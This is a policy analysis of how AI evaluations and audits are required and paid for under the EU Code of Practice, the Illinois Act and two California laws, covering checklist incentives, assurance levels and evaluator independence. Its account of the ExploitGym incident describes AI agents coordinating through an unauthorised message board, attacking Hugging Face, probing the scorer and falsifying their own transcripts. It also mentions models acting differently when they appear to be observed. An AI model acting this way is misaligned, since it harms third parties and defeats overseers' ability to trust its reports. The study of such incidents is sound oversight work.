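A developer that wants to know whether its model is dangerous benefits when testing reveals an unexpected flaw, because it can fix the flaw before an attacker finds it. When the aim is to satisfy a regulator, the developer needs evidence the regulator will accept, and a completed checklist works well. Lawyers can check that nothing is missing, officials can compare it with last year's, and the company can point to it if something later goes wrong.

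An unexpected finding mainly creates problems for a company that buys testing to comply with the law. The company may have to report the finding or delay a launch to deal with it, and a plaintiff may later ask why the company released the model anyway. An evaluator that hopes for another contract therefore has a reason to complete the checklist and investigate no further.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a more general version of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer hires someone to do two jobs but can measure the results of only one. A teacher, for example, has to teach basic skills and encourage curiosity, but tests measure only the basic skills fairly well.

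In the model, the worker's pay is w = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, where b is a fixed sum, x₁ and x₂ are the measured results of the two jobs, and a₁ and a₂ are the bonus rates for those results. Every measurement contains some random error. The larger the error, the more a bonus makes the worker's pay depend on chance, and the more the employer has to offer to make the job acceptable. If x₂ is almost pure noise, the best bonus rate for that job is zero.

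The employer could still pay a high bonus for the job it can measure, but the worker's time is limited, so that bonus would draw hours away from the other job. An employer that needs both jobs done may do best to pay a flat wage with no bonuses. This works as long as the worker cares enough to do some of each job without a bonus.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 days to divide between fixed tests and exploration. Both have diminishing returns, because the evaluator runs the most important fixed tests first and finds the easiest surprises early in exploration. The table gives invented scores for how much the evaluator learns about the model from each split.

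| Days on fixed tests | Days on exploration | Value of fixed tests | Value of exploration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 15 | 5 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 50 | **110** |
| 5 | 15 | 40 | 65 | 105 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

With a flat fee of $100,000, the evaluator earns the same however it spends its time. If it cares at all about what it learns, it splits its time evenly, which is also best for the public.

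Now suppose the buyer pays $60,000 plus $4,000 for each day of fixed tests. The evaluator still earns $100,000 from the even split, but it earns $140,000 from 20 days of fixed tests. Say it values each point in the table at $500 for its reputation. If it gives up exploration, it loses 35 points, worth $17,500 to it, and earns an extra $40,000. It therefore spends all 20 days on fixed tests, and the buyer pays 40% more for work that reveals about a third less. A bonus of $800 a day would be too small to move the evaluator away from the even split.

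This can happen even if the contract does not pay by the day or by the test. If developers rehire evaluators that complete the list and drop those that leave items blank, the prospect of repeat business has the same effect as the bonus.

The problem may be worse than Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests. The employer in their model wants both jobs done, but a compliance buyer may not want exploration at all, and even an evaluator on a flat fee could lose its next contract over an awkward finding. Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the two jobs to different people. A developer could hire one firm to run the checklist and another to explore, but a rule would have to require it to hire the second.

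All this is theory, though compulsory audits in older industries offer some evidence of how compliance buyers behave. For frontier AI, the Illinois audits have not begun and outsiders rarely see the reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office, so for now the best way to check the theory is to look at what the rules reward.

### Illinois and California

Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If a disaster happens later, an auditor that followed an accepted procedure can defend its work more easily than one that pursued a hunch and missed something else. The auditor must also report whether the developer has "substantially complied", which means checking the developer's conduct against each of its duties.

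The audit leaves room for judgment because the auditor has to explain deviations and assess internal controls. Finding out why managers ignored a bad test result requires more than a checklist. But the Act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, gives the auditor a right to "materials" and doesn't mention interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people. He says an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, September 2026).

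Developers can also shape the audit through the promises in their frameworks. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that nobody can meaningfully audit a statement such as "we may also solicit external expert input". Concrete promises are easier to audit, but they also make the audit more like a checklist. A company could avoid this by making a concrete promise of open-ended investigation, such as giving an outside team four weeks with a model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests and letting the team choose its own questions. The auditor would then check that the team had the promised time, access and freedom, without having to judge its findings.

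California's SB 813 requires applicants for IVO status to declare the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, the state's procedures for suspending an IVO must take into account whether it failed to follow appropriate standards or keep adequate documentation. An IVO that abandons its declared tests to follow a lead therefore runs some risk of suspension.

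The risk was greater in an earlier draft, which would have required an IVO to carry out the plan it submitted with its application, according to the bill's history on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site. The final law only requires the IVO to report changes each year. The state must also review its own criteria regularly to keep up with technology and best practice, so IVOs have some room to improve their methods.

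SB 813 favours checklists more strongly through its effect on lawsuits. The law declares an audit relevant to a lawsuit if the auditor followed a standard identified under the law. It gives no such assurance to work outside any standard, however much that work reveals, so developers have a legal reason to buy audits that follow one. The original bill again went further. If a state-approved private body had certified a developer's model, the bill would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have made the certificate worth much more to the developer than the certifier's findings.

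### The EU Code

The Code favours fixed tests most strongly in its exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, since one of the conditions compares benchmark scores. Another condition is that the new model has no "known" difference that could be expected to raise the risk materially. A developer that explores its model thoroughly is more likely to discover such a difference, and so lose the exemption, than one that runs only the benchmarks. The Code limits the advantage of running only the benchmarks by requiring a safety margin for missing information, but the developer decides how wide the margin should be.

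When the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does require an outside evaluation, its demands are hard to meet with a standard checklist. Its safety chapter calls for elicitation that is at least state of the art. Evaluators must match the skill of people who might misuse the model and give the model the tools and software it will have in use. They must also reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. If the developer relies on safeguards to justify a release, evaluators must test those safeguards under attack.

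These demands change with the technology. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond accepted best practice. Methods beyond the state of the art also count as "appropriate" if they suit the purpose. The time an evaluator gets should reflect how new its method is, so an evaluator that wants to try something unusual can cite the Code when it asks for more than 20 business days.

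The same chapter calls for reproducible results, meaning that other researchers get consistent answers when they repeat the test with the same inputs. A fixed test is easier to reproduce than a month of open-ended investigation. The Code also calls for evidence that results apply outside the test environment, and lists detailed inspection of what the model did as one way to show that a test is sound. Evaluators can meet both demands by exploring first and then turning their findings into a repeatable test.

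Overall, the Code supports exploration better than the American rules do. Its weakness is that the developer chooses the evaluator and makes the initial decision about what counts as "adequate" or "appropriate". A developer that wants only a checklist could hire a firm known for running one and describe the checklist as state of the art, and the AI Office would then have to show that it wasn't.

### What fixed tests do well

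Fixed tests let a regulator compare developers. If five companies run the same biology test under the same conditions, the regulator can tell which model scored highest and whether scores are rising. It can't make that comparison from five exploratory reports that each cover a different problem.

Checklists also set a minimum, which makes it harder to leave out an important test. Without one, an evaluator who is careless or eager to please the client can call almost anything an exploration and report finding nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that rigid standards encourage box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for favourable opinions and auditors cut corners. It also recommends that auditors register their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they know the results, a good scientific practice that keeps them from adjusting the test to fit the conclusion.

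A minimum is useful only while its tests remain informative. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Goodhart's law, that people who must meet a target work on the target and neglect what it was meant to measure. It adds that standards usually take years to update, while AI can change within months. A list of tests that legislators or auditors wrote in 2026 could be out of date by the first Illinois audit.

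Models can also respond to the test itself. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models' behaviour varied with who appeared to be talking to them. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the person appeared to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have identified the person. A clean result on a familiar test may therefore be weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use than it once was.

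NYU Stern defends the Illinois audit on different grounds. It calls the audit "relatively modest" because auditors examine only a company's own promises, and adds that experts generally regard safety benchmarks as contested. On this view, the law requires only what auditors can already do competently.

That is a good argument for auditing a company's conduct, but it doesn't support a compulsory list of model tests. If experts disagree about which benchmarks matter, legislators who choose some now may choose the wrong ones. Uncertainty about the tests is also a reason to fund exploration, because that is how researchers discover what the next tests should measure. NYU Stern itself wants other states to go further than Illinois by setting standards for what counts as an adequate safety framework.

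### Requiring depth without fixing the questions

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that a standard could use to specify how deep an audit must go. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, given the time and access it had. The table summarises the levels.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
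|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of a model through an API, its written reasoning, a little non-public information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Raw model outputs, samples of logs, decision records, safety documents, staff across departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and long-running concealment |
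| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inside of every model, internal messages about safety, authority to examine any area | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat, and tampered hardware from suppliers |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to break the model, and largely takes the company's word for everything else. It might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. The best outside assessments had reached this level by January 2026.

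An AAL-2 auditor verifies more for itself. It repeats some of the company's internal tests, attacks the model in ways standard tests don't cover, and interviews staff to learn how they make decisions in practice. It can detect sloppiness and selective reporting of good results, and it checks that the model it examined is the one the company deployed. The paper predicted that this level would be feasible by mid-2026.

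AAL-3 would replace the single assessment with years of oversight. The auditor would review major training runs and releases as they happen, and could investigate any concern. Accounting for how the company uses its computing power would help reveal large training runs it had not disclosed.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Several independent teams would verify its hardware and records, giving enough confidence to enforce an international treaty. The paper describes this as infeasible for now, and AAL-3 as very difficult at best. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

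In terms of Holmström and Milgrom's model, the levels specify the inputs to work whose quality is hard to measure. A buyer can't easily tell how good an exploration was, but it can check that the auditor had three months, the right logs and permission to change course. *Frontier AI Auditing* also argues that auditors should choose their own metrics and adjust their scope as problems emerge. It calls loosely structured attempts to break a model "essential" for finding new kinds of failure.

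The levels can't ensure that an auditor investigates beyond routine checks, and a firm could spend three months on those alone. Some of the paper's proposals for judging audits also favour routine checks, such as testing whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence and having a second auditor repeat the work. Auditors who follow the same checklist will usually agree more than auditors who follow their own leads.

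Deeper audits would also cost more. The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at least about $1 million, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Seven developers buying one AAL-2 audit each would spend at least $7 million a year, compared with $4.2 million in the middle estimate for Illinois. Many of the paper's contributors work at organisations that could sell these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work well but also stand to gain from more demand for it.

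No mandate adopts the levels, and the existing mandates don't match them exactly. The Code's four-week evaluation is about as long as AAL-1 but can include much deeper access to the model. The Illinois audit covers the records and controls that an AAL-2 auditor would examine, but not the model tests. Illinois could still come to require AAL-2 in practice, because an auditor could argue that "best practices" demanded it if the field accepted that level as normal. NYU Stern suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, and that guidance would be a natural place to say that best practices include AAL-2.

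### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to cooperate and eventually attacked Hugging Face.

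OpenAI asked outsiders to examine what had happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free API credits. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, they spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

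The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back in early August, after they raised questions in their first report about how the company had put together the data, and again in mid-August, after they noted that the records were incomplete. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

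They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, which the agents had built in the storage area of a tool for installing software. About 700 joined the attack. One agent coordinated much of the work by assigning tasks to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that would help the group.

The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI had not built. The agents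 looked for ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained some successful small-scale falsification.

A capability test of a single agent could not have shown this, because the behaviour depended on many agents sharing a tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns more generally that components which look safe separately can be unsafe together. The researchers also needed time to correct their mistakes. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of the agents' project, but it was part of an agent's name.

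The work was not completely open-ended, since it addressed seven agreed questions and OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a narrower window, from 7 to 13 July, when most of the important events occurred. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. The records were missing a small part of the activity, and the researchers relied heavily on error-prone AI agents to analyse the rest.

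OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public one. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

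### Would any mandate have paid for it?

None of the legal mandates requires an outsider to carry out an open-ended investigation. The EU Code comes closest. A signatory must investigate the causes of a serious incident, which probably includes a cyberattack on another company, and send the AI Office an analysis of what the model did, what led to it and which safeguards failed. But the Code's provisions on incidents make this the company's own job.

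If an incident undermined the developer's reasons for accepting a model's risks, the developer would have to redo the risk assessment, possibly with new tests by outside evaluators. Those evaluators would examine whether the model was likely to do something similar again, but they would not necessarily get the records of the incident. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal model that OpenAI had not released.

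Illinois requires even less. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident apply only when there is death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition most likely to fit covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The behaviour must also occur outside a test designed to bring it out. The falsified transcripts might qualify, because ExploitGym was testing hacking rather than deception. If they did, the developer would have to report only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

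The yearly Illinois audit would not guarantee an outside investigation after a serious incident either. If OpenAI committed in its framework to arranging one after every serious incident, the auditor could report a failure to do so, but Illinois doesn't require that commitment. California's SB 813 could produce an independent verification organization (IVO) with the skills to investigate, but no developer has to hire it.

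Cost is not the main obstacle. If the three researchers worked on the case full time for the four weeks between their first visit and publication, their labour was worth about $106,000 at AVERI's staff costs. Computing brings the total to roughly $500,000, which is less than the middle estimate for one Illinois audit. Because computing makes up about four-fifths of the total, a law that paid investigators' salaries but relied on the developer to provide computing voluntarily would not have secured this investigation.

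According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on LessWrong, objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and proposed that the law force companies to accept outside investigators once an incident passes a set level of severity. The commenter compared this to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes.

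Such a duty would take effect after an event and let the investigators decide what to ask, so it would suit exploratory work better than a yearly audit does. It would also stop a company from setting the dates and questions in its own favour. OpenAI answered the researchers' questions and gave them a more complete set of transcripts for their third visit, but a company acting under compulsion might hand over only what the law listed. Legislators would therefore have to define the investigators' access to records, staff and computing at least as carefully as the Code defines access for evaluators.

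## Can an evaluator be independent of the developer that pays it?

An evaluator or auditor can be paid by a developer and still count as independent under the EU Code, the Illinois Act and both California laws, but the texts differ on how close the relationship may be. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer probably fails the Code's test but probably passes in Illinois, as long as its fees don't depend on its findings and neither side has a financial stake in the other.

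Even an evaluator that passes every test of independence has reasons to please a developer that can decline to hire it again. The remedies would have someone other than the developer choose or pay the evaluator, and all of them have drawbacks.

### What each text forbids

The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies to help ensure this. The glossary doesn't define "dependence" or mention fees. Dependence must mean more than ordinary reliance, because the Code requires the developer to supply the model, computing resources and engineering support for each evaluation.

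The Illinois Act, in the General Assembly's text, forbids a large frontier developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", which normally means a stake such as shares or a loan, and it sets no minimum size. Read literally, the Act could disqualify a large accounting firm that owns a few shares in Google's parent company. It is less clear about shares that individual auditors own. The firm must list its staff's conflicts of interest in the audit report, but a listed conflict doesn't necessarily disqualify the firm.

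The enacted text of California's SB 813 on GovBuddy lets an independent verification organization (IVO) accept payment from a company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO should also have "no operational or management dependence" on that company. This wording is so close to the Code's that legislators probably borrowed it and left out "financial", which would have been hard to reconcile with letting IVOs take fees. The market-rate limit, which Illinois lacks, guards against inflated fees, which can work as gifts. But developers and evaluators keep most fees secret, so the state may struggle to establish the market rate.

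AB 1405 applies to anyone who conducts a covered AI audit in California. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the law and its earlier versions, an auditor must turn down the work if it has any interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. These include financial interests and business or employment ties. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself disqualify the auditor.

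The law also stops auditors from reviewing their own work. If Anthropic paid a firm to design a test, that firm could not later conduct a covered audit that required it to judge the test. METR's template for a safety framework shouldn't cause the same problem, because METR published it for anyone to use rather than designing it for a particular client.

AB 1405 also bars anyone working on an audit from seeking or negotiating a job with the audited company. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that ban, so auditors can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm calls the law's independence standards "rigorous". That is a fair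 description of the limits on former developer staff, but it overstates the limits on auditors who hope to work for the developer later.

### An evaluator with one big client

Suppose an evaluator earns $2.5 million a year. One developer pays $1.5 million of this (60%) in fixed fees at market rates, with $0.6 million for a yearly compliance audit and $0.9 million for model tests. The rest comes from grants. The evaluator and the developer own no part of each other, and none of the evaluator's staff used to work for the developer.

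In Illinois, the evaluator should count as independent even though it expects future fees from the developer. A critic could call that expectation a financial interest, but the Act expressly allows payment and sets no limit on it. That permission would be pointless if the fees themselves were a forbidden interest.

The evaluator would probably pass under SB 813 too, because it charges market rates that don't depend on its findings. But the state agency that writes the criteria must also consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgment, and it could limit how much an IVO earns from one client.

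AB 1405 is harder to apply. It protects the $0.6 million as reasonable pay for an audit, but the $0.9 million is pay for other work. The agency could decide that a client that pays so much would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgment. If the developer's framework promised outside tests and this evaluator ran them, an audit of that promise could also require the evaluator to review its own work. California may therefore push developers to hire one firm for testing and another for auditing.

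The evaluator probably isn't independent under the EU Code. If the developer left, the evaluator would have to replace $1.5 million or dismiss more than half its staff, which is financial dependence in the ordinary sense. Fixed fees and a contractual right to publish probably wouldn't change this. The developer could argue that the definition is about control and that these terms are enough to keep the evaluator free, but that reading makes the word "financial" almost redundant. It also fits badly with the Code's purpose, because an evaluator that can't afford to lose its client serves that purpose poorly.

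The Code doesn't specify what share of an evaluator's income can acceptably come from one developer, and that share may not be the best measure of independence. An evaluator with two years of savings and other clients waiting can give up a client that provides 60% of its income more easily than one with no savings can give up a client that provides 30%. A signatory that wanted to defend its choice of evaluator could ask the evaluator to show that it would survive losing the contract.

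The table applies the four texts to this evaluator and to three other arrangements.

| Arrangement | EU Code | Illinois | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of income from one developer, in fixed fees | Probably fails | Probably passes | Probably passes | Unclear |
| A bonus for a favourable result | Almost certainly fails | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
| The developer owns 1% of the evaluator | Probably passes | Fails | Unclear | Unclear |
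| The evaluator reviews a test it designed for the developer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Fails |

An evaluator can therefore count as independent under the Code but not under the Illinois Act, or the reverse. A small shareholding creates an interest without making the evaluator dependent on the developer, so it could break only the Illinois rule. A large fixed-fee contract does make the evaluator dependent, which could break the Code's rule, but it doesn't create the kind of interest that Illinois forbids. A developer that wants to use the same firm under both rules has to avoid both arrangements.

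A strict reading of the Code would also have the awkward side effect of making one of its two exemptions easier to claim. Few organisations can test frontier models well, and many of them already work for developers. If the EU's AI Office disqualified those with one dominant client, more signatories could claim the exemption by truthfully reporting that they had looked for a qualified independent evaluator and found none.

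### Guidance on "dependence"

The European Commission has not publicly defined the phrase, and its questions and answers on the Code, last updated in July 2026, don't explain it. The Commission wrote that the AI Office's workshop on outside evaluators would inform the development of "robust requirements", but it doesn't appear to have published a definition since. The instructions that developers received in August may address what the phrase means, though press accounts don't mention this.

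Any guidance from the AI Office would matter a lot, because signatories agree to follow it when interpreting the safety chapter. The European Commission confirms in a general FAQ that the Office may clarify the Code's concepts through such guidance.

Until then, the EU's rules for other experts offer some clues. The strictest rule applies to the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, whose members may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider of AI models during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. EU officials had already written this ban on contracts before the Code came out in July 2025, but the Code's drafters chose the looser word "dependence", which suggests that payment alone doesn't disqualify an evaluator.

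The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission judges the independence of experts it appoints to evaluate models on its behalf. The Commission considers any shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the developer in question "or any other provider". None of these automatically disqualifies an expert.

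The Regulation doesn't govern evaluators whom developers hire under the Code, but the AI Office could easily adopt a similar list. Considering an evaluator's contracts with other developers makes sense in a market with about seven likely customers. An evaluator may go easy on a developer it has no contract with so that its existing clients don't come to see the evaluator as difficult.

Auditors in other fields have also had to work without a precise threshold for independence. *Independence and Independent Scrutiny* (2014), European guidance on auditing, describes independence as "a continuum rather than a binary condition" and calls a sufficient degree of it difficult, if not impossible, to quantify. That description is reasonable, but it doesn't help a developer that has to decide by a launch date whether its evaluator qualifies. A presumption would be more useful. For example, the AI Office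 could treat an evaluator as dependent if more than a certain share of its income came from the developer, unless the evaluator could show otherwise.

### What a fixed fee leaves in place

A ban on result-based fees may change little, since OpenAI already has a policy of never tying payment to results. Under such a ban, a developer could still reward a lenient evaluator in other ways.

The evaluator's most obvious incentive to soften a report is the prospect of repeat business. Suppose an evaluator earns $1.5 million a year from a developer and believes that a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 20 percentage points. Its expected loss is $300,000 in the first year, or $1.5 million over five years if the work would otherwise have continued that long. Illinois forbids the developer to offer the evaluator $300,000 for a gentle report, but the risk of losing the client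 creates much the same incentive.

The evaluator's reputation also gives it a reason to report problems. But losing a client costs it money immediately, while missing a problem damages its reputation only if someone else finds out. In a proposal published by Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie cite research on financial auditing, where such incentives "systematically bias findings toward management-friendly outcomes".

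A developer can also benefit from choosing its auditor even when every auditor reports its findings honestly. If three firms honestly disagree about how many deadlines a developer can miss and still have "substantially complied" with the Illinois Act, the developer can hire the most lenient one. This becomes easier after the first year, because every large developer has to publish a redacted copy of its audit report, which the others can read before they choose. The Illinois Act doesn't require a developer to explain why it changed auditors. The EU Code requires a signatory to justify its choice of evaluator, but only to the AI Office.

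Because developers control access, they can influence even evaluators that take no fee, as the limits in OpenAI's November 2026 agreements show. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to write cautiously, and METR has admitted feeling that pressure. The Illinois auditor is in a stronger position because it has a legal right to the materials it needs, though the developer can still slow the work with security rules.

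The developer also decides what the public can read. In Illinois, it makes the redactions in the published audit report, and the Act gives the auditor no right to contest them or to publish its own version. AB 1405 helps a little by requiring the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in its evidence or access. But the auditor only has to give that report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

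Payment in kind, such as free computing credits, is harder to classify than a fee. Credits cost the developer less than their list price but can save an evaluator hundreds of thousands of dollars. Credits for a specific evaluation shouldn't threaten independence under the EU Code, which requires the developer to provide enough computing for the test. Credits for the evaluator's other research are more worrying, because the developer can withdraw them after a critical report. In Illinois, neither kind is obviously a "financial interest", since credits don't give the evaluator a stake in the developer. SB 813 limits payment to market rates, and that limit might cover credits for other research if the state treats them as payment.

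Individual evaluators also have financial ties to developers. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave AI companies often hold shares they can't sell for a certain period. Such a person could work for an evaluator that takes no money from developers and still lose a lot of money if their former employer's valuation fell. Under AB 1405, a large shareholding could disqualify the auditor, but the law sets no threshold.

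### A common fund or a public levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay evaluators, so that no developer picked its own. They base the idea on TÜV, the German system of independent safety inspection. TÜV began with an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

Each large AI company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. At capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion a year, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which the proposal compares with the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, partly to address antitrust concerns about competitors pooling resources.

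The suggested rate looks far too high for the mandates alone. A company at the bottom of the range would pay about $9.5 million, the middle estimate for all new spending under the EU Code and the Illinois Act. Seven companies paying $10 million each would raise $70 million. They could cover the new work alone by paying about 0.007%. The higher rate would make sense if the fund also paid for longer investigations or research into better tests.

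The fund appears compatible with the existing rules. Illinois requires a developer to hire an auditor and allows the developer to pay, but doesn't require it to, so the developer could sign a contract with an auditor that the fund chooses and pays. The EU Code likewise requires a signatory to ensure that the outside evaluation happens, whoever pays for it.

The main objection is that companies could leave the fund. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can stop paying, and one that never joined saves money while its competitors pay. Companies might also influence the fund through whoever appoints its board. A fund that buys most of the field's work would become every evaluator's main client. It would have less reason than a developer to want favorable results, but an evaluator that had a dispute with its managers would struggle to find other work. Developers would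 also keep the influence that comes from controlling access to their models, since the fund couldn't provide that access.

A compulsory levy under a public body would stop companies from leaving. Split equally among seven developers, the middle estimate comes to about $1.4 million a year each, a trivial sum for most of them. AB 1405 already creates a state fund that collects fees from registered auditors, but it caps those fees at the reasonable cost of running the system, so paying for audits would require a new law.

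A levy would replace dependence on developers with dependence on a government. Legislators could cut the budget or spend the money on something else, and a government that wanted domestic developers to succeed might not welcome bad findings. Public procurement can also be slow, which would be a serious problem for tests that must finish before a launch.

### Letting a regulator choose

A regulator could assign evaluators even if developers still paid them. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient firm, and an evaluator would not need to please one client to get its next job.

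The Commission's 2026 Regulation shows how assignment could work. The Commission chooses experts for its own evaluations from people who answer a public call, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel. A developer can object on grounds such as a lack of independence, but it can't choose the experts. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the experts do. These rules remove several of the pressures, but only when the Commission decides to evaluate a model itself. Developers still choose the evaluators for routine evaluations under the Code.

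To extend assignment to those evaluations, the AI Office would have to know which organisations were good at which tests and have one available for every launch. A poor match could waste most of a four-week evaluation. Developers would also object to giving secrets to a firm they had not chosen, particularly one that worked for a competitor. The best evidence on whether assignment and central payment improve honesty comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

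Rotation is a milder version of the same idea. Koivula and Tlaie suggest replacing the evaluators who work with a company after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for auditors of listed companies. This would limit how close the evaluators and the developer became, but each new team would have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

### Capping income from one client

An income cap would replace the Code's vague phrase with a number, and financial auditing offers a precedent. *Specific threats to objectivity with relevant safeguards*, a set of course notes on auditing, gives a limit of 10% of a firm's total fees from a listed client and 15% from any other. The notes also warn against "lowballing", where an auditor charges little for an audit to win more lucrative work from the same client. An evaluator might similarly underprice a compliance audit to win a contract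 for model testing.

With so few developers, evaluators would find these limits very hard to meet. A firm with a 15% cap needs at least seven clients, so one that worked only for the seven likely buyers of Illinois audits would have to earn almost the same amount from each. With a 10% cap it would need ten clients, more than exist in the middle estimate. The evaluator in the example could accept at most $375,000 from its main client under the 15% rule. To take on a single $0.6 million audit, it would need a total income of $4 million.

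A cap would therefore favour accounting firms with thousands of other clients, and nonprofits with large grants if the rule counted grants as income. It would shut out most specialist start-ups and wouldn't guarantee good behaviour at the large firms. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world, so no single client's fees would have come near such a cap. But the partners responsible for a big client can depend on it even if the firm doesn't.

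A looser cap, perhaps 40% in a firm's first years and lower later, would suit a young market better. It would prevent an evaluator from relying on one dominant client but still let a firm start with three clients.

### Refusing the money

Some evaluators have dealt with the problem by refusing developers' cash. METR and AVERI both have publicly stated policies of doing so, though they accept free computing. Transluce agreed to charge OpenAI no fee, but only under one agreement, which doesn't commit it to working for free elsewhere.

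By contrast, Epoch AI has tried to charge at least as much as consultants would. This fits SB 813's reference to market rates. It also helps independence, because a developer that pays full price isn't receiving a favour it could later ask the evaluator to return.

An evaluator that refuses cash has no fee to lose, but it may still not be independent under the Code. If it couldn't continue its research without free credits, it might be operationally dependent on the developer that supplies them. It could reduce this risk by taking credits from several companies, as AVERI does, or by keeping enough money in reserve to buy computing at the normal price. The second option is expensive because computing can cost far more than the evaluators' labour.

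The policy also leaves evaluators dependent on a few donors. Some of AVERI's donors have worked at AI companies, so their money may have come indirectly from the industry. Donors can change their priorities as easily as developers can change auditors, and their grants don't automatically grow when a new law creates more work.

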